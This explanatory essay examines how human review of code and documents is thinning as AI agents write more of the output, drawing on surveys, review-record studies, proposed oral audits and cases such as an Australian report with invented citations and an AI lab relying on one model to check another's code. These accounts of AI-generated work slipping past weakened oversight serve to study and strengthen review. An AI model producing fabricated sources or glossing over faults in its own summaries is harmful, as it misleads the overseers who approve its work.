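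These were also only the changes that maintainers had accepted. Maintainers merged 90 per cent of the closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 38 per cent of those from Devin, an agent made by the company Cognition. A polished appearance clearly didn't guarantee approval, although some closed pull requests are abandoned rather than rejected, and a maintainer can reject a change on impression just as easily as approve it.

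Other faults, such as duplicated code, never lead to a revert. *More Code, Less Reuse (2026)* measured how closely new code repeats other code and found an average score of 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Duplicated code works when it is added, but it can cause a bug months later if someone corrects one copy without knowing about the other. A reviewer can prevent this only if she remembers the first copy, because the diff won't show it.

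He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that they can't rule out slower damage. That seems right. Stable revert rates could mean that the reviews people stopped writing weren't catching much, that AI reviewers and tests caught the same faults, or that better models wrote code with fewer faults. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which people's participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after release. Nobody knows whether that still holds when an AI system has commented first.

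### What an approval leaves unrecorded

An approval without comments is the least informative entry in these records, and researchers don't agree on how to count it. A study by He and colleagues counts it as a human review, whereas Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed. By the second rule, human review at the company would have fallen from about 39 to 21 per cent, instead of from 89 to 68. The company's 68 per cent is therefore not directly comparable with the 30 per cent in open-source projects, and by a common rule the company's figure would be lower.

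Under either rule, the records can't show whether the person who approved a change had read it. They show even less about presentation, because none of these studies scored how polished a change or its description was, or compared tidy and untidy versions of the same change. When a team adopts agents, its changes get longer and more numerous, the descriptions become more uniform, and their authors may know the code less well, all within a few months. Adjusting for size removes the difference in length but doesn't separate the effects of the others.

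To isolate the effect of descriptions, a company could randomly choose, for each pull request, whether to show reviewers the agent's full description or only a list of changed files. It could then compare how many bugs surfaced later in each group.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose oral examinations in which expert auditors would question teams at companies developing the most advanced AI about a piece of their work, such as a change to how a model is trained. For every question about the design, the code or how the work was done, at least one person in the room would have to know the answer. If the team failed on something important, the company would have to halt any release that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood the work.

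The auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a fraction *f* of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that *k* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If a quarter of reviews would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that fails. If only one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, so auditors would also need to use warning signs, such as a sudden drop in comments per line, to choose which reviews to audit.

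The researchers illustrate the method with an invented case. A team of five has built a tool that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best result on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 per cent of the code, every pull request was reviewed and all the tests passed. The team leader explains the design well and says that the tool ignores any experiment that stops early. When the auditors ask to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the tool instead replaces missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The tool could therefore have passed on an unfinished experiment as the best result, and nobody present knows whether it has.

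No company has tried these audits. They examine the people who directed the work, and might leave out someone who approved it with a click. But even a small trial would help researchers interpret the records. If teams whose comments per line had fallen did worse in the examination than teams whose comments per line had held steady, researchers would have some evidence that the comment rate is a sign of understanding, which they currently have to assume.

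## Reviewers' own accounts and documented cases

A reviewer can often explain why she approved a 600-line change without a comment, which review records don't show. She knows whether she was short of time, whether the change was too long to follow, and whether its author could answer her questions. She is much less likely to know that polish misled her, because if she approved faulty code for its tidiness, she believes the code is good. Surveys and interviews will therefore tend to make length and workload look more important than polish, even if polish does as much harm.

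### What developers say has changed

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied developers at their own company, a large multinational that gives its staff wide access to AI tools. They interviewed 24 people, most chosen for their heavy review load, and surveyed another 2,590 in July and August 2026. Respondents who had worked professionally before AI-assisted coding also said whether they now ran into various problems more or less often.

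| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
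| The author couldn't explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

The admission that reviews fall short is fairly credible, since people have more reason to exaggerate their thoroughness than to understate it. Among developers, 56 per cent also said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, while 22 per cent said it had become easier. One interviewee said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

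Developers reported seeing fewer descriptions that lack context, yet spending extra time on poorly explained changes more often. These answers seem to conflict, but they may both be true if AI has increased the number of changes that have a description at all, because interviewees said that these descriptions often leave out why the author made the change. A reviewer would notice an empty description immediately, but would have to read a full one to find that the reason is missing. The presence of a description would then make the gap harder to notice. However, partly different groups may have answered the two questions, because each respondent saw only some of the comparison questions.

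The survey probably missed the least engaged reviewers. The researchers invited only people who had posted a comment on the company's code platform in the previous six weeks, which excluded anyone who approved everything without commenting. About 9 per cent of those invited gave usable answers, and people with strong feelings about code review may have been more likely to reply.

Some of the answers also affect how to interpret the review records. When asked how they manage their attention, 38 per cent of respondents said they were selective about which comments to leave and skipped minor issues. A team that does this will write fewer comments per thousand lines even if it reads just as closely. AI use can raise the number of comments instead. Of those asked about their use of AI, 46 per cent generate comments with it and post a selection, and 23 per cent have it post comments automatically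 without editing them. If such comments appear under a reviewer's own name, researchers will count them as human, and a review may look substantive when no person has read the code.

### Authors who pass on code they haven't read

Students who built a web game with an agent had trouble explaining their own code, and interviews by Newman and colleagues suggest that professionals do too. One developer described asking code authors why they hadn't done something differently and being told, in effect, that the AI had done it that way and they had left it. Another ended up coaching an author's agent through review comments, while the author only passed messages between them.

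Reviewers used to read less closely when an author had a good record, which made sense when authors wrote the code themselves. An author's reputation, like polish, is now less informative because careful and careless engineers can submit the same agent's work. One interviewee said that he now has to examine every change as though an intern had written it, because he can't tell how much attention its author gave it.

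Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and repeated old mistakes, but survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues point out that the interviewees were senior people with unusually heavy review loads, and that some worked on old code that AI tools handle badly. Another possible reason for the difference is that an author with an agent can respond to every comment with very little work, so authors may address more comments while understanding fewer of them.

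Most respondents (71 per cent) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, while 14 per cent disagreed. This shift could be an improvement if automated tools reliably catch smaller faults, or it could happen because reviewers no longer have time to read every line. Newman and colleagues find evidence for both. The risk is missing a serious fault in a detail. One interviewee described an AI-written change to mail software that fixed one problem but introduced another, which affected how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the new problem only after merging the change.

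### What reviewers find helpful before a review

Developers then chose the two most helpful measures from those they had used or seen used. The table's last column divides the third column by the second, which gives roughly the share of people familiar with a measure who chose it.

| Measure | Used or seen used | In top two | Share of those familiar with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
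| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Changes must be ready before a review starts | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| The system blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Reviewers learn how the change was made, including any use of AI | 18% | 10% | 56% |
| Reviewers get training or sessions for sharing tools | 12% | 10% | 83% |

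Developers named self-review by the author most often, but partly because many of them have encountered it. Few have tried training or size limits, and both do much better when counted as a share of the people who have tried them. These shares are only a rough guide, since someone who had seen just two measures may have named both without thinking much of either. They also reflect what reviewers liked, and a measure could make reviewing more pleasant without helping anyone find more faults.

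Self-review might reduce both length and misplaced trust. An author who reads the change first can remove unnecessary code and answer questions about what remains. But an author can also meet a self-review requirement by running an AI reviewer and forwarding the result. One manager asks his engineers to run a review agent before they submit a change, then runs the same check himself to see whether they did. He can't tell from this whether they understand the code.

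AI review didn't solve the problem of volume for these developers. Although 78 per cent said it had improved the quality of their reviews, those who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues think heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI review, which is more plausible than the tools creating the workload. But the tools do add to what developers have to read, and 53 per cent of respondents found AI comments too wordy or complex at least half the time. After relying on AI, 46 per cent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

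Reviewers who credit AI with better reviews and those who say their reviews have become less thorough were probably making different comparisons. A reviewer may do better on a 600-line change with an AI tool than without one, but still do worse than she did on 60-line changes three years ago.

### Reviewing code without understanding all of it

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software teams. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, though the other 74 per cent may include people who were fairly confident. Two-thirds said that pull requests had grown.

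Eighty-two per cent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. In answer to another question, 58 per cent said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11 per cent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. If the same people answered both questions, at least 51 per cent must have reported both that manual review was the norm and that their own understanding was incomplete. A company can therefore review all its code by hand even if many of its reviewers couldn't explain the code they approve.

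Only 18 per cent said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system, and 68 per cent said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. More time wouldn't fully solve this, because a reviewer could spend it on the wrong files.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies conclude that people can't keep up. Its chief executive told Kerner that nobody can read all this code line by line while doing the rest of their job, "so people skim". The survey's findings are consistent with that, but it didn't measure skimming.

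The figures also depend heavily on the question. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, another company that sells tools for checking code, only 48 per cent said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). This is not directly comparable with LeadDev's 82 per cent, because "always" is stricter than "most or all", and a developer checks her own work before committing it at an earlier stage than a colleague reviews it before a merge.

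An honest answer about how someone does one task may not describe how they do a similar one. In the survey of developers who use coding agents, most of those who said they carefully reviewed AI-generated code often approved some of the agents' actions without close review. Self-report is good evidence of what people find difficult and what they have tried. Researchers need planted faults to measure how much reviewers miss, and they need records like those that He and colleagues analysed at the company with the doubling target to measure how often anyone reviews at all.

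### Document reviewers and "workslop"

People who review reports and presentations make similar complaints. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang draw on an industry panel in New Zealand and conversations with organisations there. They describe "content creators" who can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on subjects they don't know, and send it to an expert for a "sanity check". The expert then spends hours correcting it. Sometimes reviewers have to let a document go because they can't cope with the speed and volume.

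Tate and Yang say that a document's author used to do about 80 per cent of the work and its reviewer 20 per cent, and that these shares have now more than reversed. The reviewer's share could grow this way even if she spent no longer on each document. Suppose a report once took its author 40 hours and its reviewer 10. If AI cuts the author's time to two and a half hours, the reviewer's 10 hours become 80 per cent of the total. Her workload rises because the author can now produce 16 reports in the 40 hours that one used to take.

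This account fits overload better than misjudgement, because the reviewers know they are letting doubtful work through. Tate and Yang add that overload could lead to misjudgement if exhausted experts resign and their employers replace them with junior staff who trust AI-generated content more and sign it off faster. But the essay is a commentary that doesn't state how many interviews were done or how they were chosen, so it can't show how common any of this is.

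In 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" for work made with AI that "masquerades as good work" but has too little substance to move a task forward (Fortune, 2025). Such work might mislead reviewers because it looks polished.

The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online. Their follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), reports that 41 per cent recalled receiving a specific piece of workslop that had affected their work. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* says that each incident takes an average of two hours to resolve and that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. Those two costs agree only if the $186 applies only to affected employees. It would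 total about $22 million a year for all 10,000 employees, but $8.9 million for 40 per cent of them.

*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) counts the workslop survey among those that produce eye-catching headlines from shaky methods. The survey's cost estimates depend on people's memory of how long a problem took, and recipients may not know whether a colleague used AI. Two of the survey's three authors also have a commercial interest, since they work for BetterUp, which presents its coaching platform as part of the solution.

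A bigger problem for judging review depth is that people can only report the workslop they recognised. Readers fooled by a hollow document would have counted it as good work or, more likely, not thought of it at all. The 41 per cent is therefore the share of people who recognised polished but hollow work at least once, and it doesn't measure how often such work goes unnoticed. The two hours spent on each incident also suggest that these readers looked fairly closely.

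The senders' answers avoid this difficulty, but they don't show whether the work looked polished. Niederhoffer and colleagues found that 53 per cent admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they had sent colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality, a description that also covers obviously poor drafts. Senders mostly explained that they were stretched too thin. If so, workload reduces checking twice, because busy authors leave it to reviewers who may be just as busy.

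The article also says that trust within a team "reduced workslop by 61%". A one-time survey can't establish that trust caused a reduction. Teams with lighter workloads may trust each other more and send better work, and people who feel at ease with their colleagues may rate their own documents more favorably.

### An Australian report with invented sources

Documented cases show what happened to a particular document, which surveys rarely do. But cases get reported because something went wrong or the work was remarkable, and a review that catches the mistakes in a long report before delivery usually goes unreported. Cases can therefore show how a review fails, but they can't show how often reviews fail.

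In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page report to the government. According to Fahn and Li, the report contained apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that don't exist and a misattributed legal quotation. They blame the unchecked use of AI rather than AI use in general, and acknowledge that the report's broad conclusions may have been defensible.

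The report's length of 237 pages doesn't explain this kind of error well, because a reviewer can check whether a cited paper exists without reading the report. If there were 150 references and each took two minutes to look up, checking all of them would take five hours, and checking 20 at random would take 40 minutes. If a tenth of the references were invented, that sample would include at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time. If only one in 50 were invented, the chance would fall to a third, and the reviewer would need to check all 150. Even five hours is little work for a report that somebody is paying a consulting firm to write.

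The legal quotation is harder to check because the case or statute it cites may be real, so the reviewer has to open the source, find the passage and compare the wording. A firm could still require this for every quotation in a report, since reports usually contain far fewer quotations than claims.

Weak procedure is therefore the best explanation for the invented sources. Polished presentation may have helped the errors survive, since a properly formatted reference looks like one that somebody has looked up, but it may also have played no part. Fahn and Li don't say who reviewed the report, how long the reviewers had, or whether anyone was assigned to check references. The case would be good evidence of misplaced trust if a reviewer had been told to check the references and approved them on sight, but not if nobody had that job.

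Published cases like this one probably make invented references look like a larger share of AI errors than they are. An outsider can prove that a paper doesn't exist, and the firm can hardly dispute it. If a report has real sources but a poor argument, the consultants can defend it as a matter of judgement, so there may never be a refund or a news story.

### A port too large to read

Sometimes everyone involved can see that nobody will read the whole output. In July 2026, 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, were rewritten from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The aim of such a rewrite is to keep the program's behaviour the same.

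If the Rust version was about as long as the original, a reviewer reading 5 lines a minute would need 1,785 hours, or 223 eight-hour days, to read it once. About 20 people doing nothing else could have read it in 11 days, but each would have seen only a twentieth of the code and could easily have missed conflicts between distant parts.

Comparing a port's behavior with the original program's is a good substitute for reading the new code. The original shows what the port should do, so a team can run both on the same inputs and investigate any difference. Bun suits this method because it runs JavaScript, so both versions can be given the same programs. A person can then concentrate on the differences and on behavior that is hard to test, such as what happens when the program runs out of memory.

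Comparing the old and new programs' outputs can't reveal a fault that none of the inputs trigger, or a bug that a faithful port has copied from the old program. It also can't show whether the new version is difficult to maintain. The strength of an approval based on comparison therefore depends on how much of the program's behaviour the inputs cover, and a reviewer could usefully spend her time checking that.

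The port was too long for anyone to sensibly read line by line, however untidy the code was, so polish is unlikely to explain why nobody did. The procedure could still be sound if the comparison with the earlier version was thorough. The insurance engineer couldn't rely on the same method for a new refund feature, because there would be no earlier version to compare it with. She would need tests written from the company's requirements.

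### AI laboratories that read less of their code

Companies that build AI models say that reading less code is now part of normal work. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. In its June 2026 report on AI research, Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as its model Claude writes it. One employee quoted in the report describes days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

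Two OpenAI researchers have given similar accounts. Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and said that researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of work done by models. The other, who posts as roon, wrote that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but that they now have little choice except to ask another copy of the model to read what the first one produced.

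These admissions come from people with direct experience, but only from a handful of individuals at very large companies, and those who post about their work may use agents more than most. Their employers also sell coding agents and benefit if people think the agents need little supervision. Bodkin and colleagues measured review only in open-source projects, so their figures can't confirm how the laboratories review their private code.

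The companies and their staff attribute the change to workload, which is believable given the volume of code. But some of the change is deliberate. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a series of steps for adopting AI and places Anthropic on the third. Bodkin and colleagues describe that step as one in which automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive do most of the checking, and people step in only for exceptions. An engineer who follows this procedure without reading the code is doing what the company intended, rather than being misled by polished output or worn down by a long queue.

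Anthropic measures automation with a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The company says that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the result before approving it.

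Organisations have adopted opposite rules on human review of code. Newman and colleagues quote instructions from the software company StrongDM that "Code **must not** be reviewed by humans", while guidelines from the Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, require human review for every pull request. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review, but that it tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review have their work sent to a human reviewer until their record improves.

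CodeRabbit's rule gives engineers a reason to judge the risk honestly, which many arrangements lack. LeadDev asked who would be accountable if one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it. Of the respondents, 48 per cent named the person who had requested the change, and only 14 per cent named the person who had approved it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. If that also holds for code, a company that wants careful approvals should decide before the merge who will be accountable for them.

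Having a second model read the code doesn't remove the problem of presentation either. The researcher then reviews the second model's account, which may be fluent, well organised and much shorter than the code. She can't tell from the account alone whether it has left out an important line.
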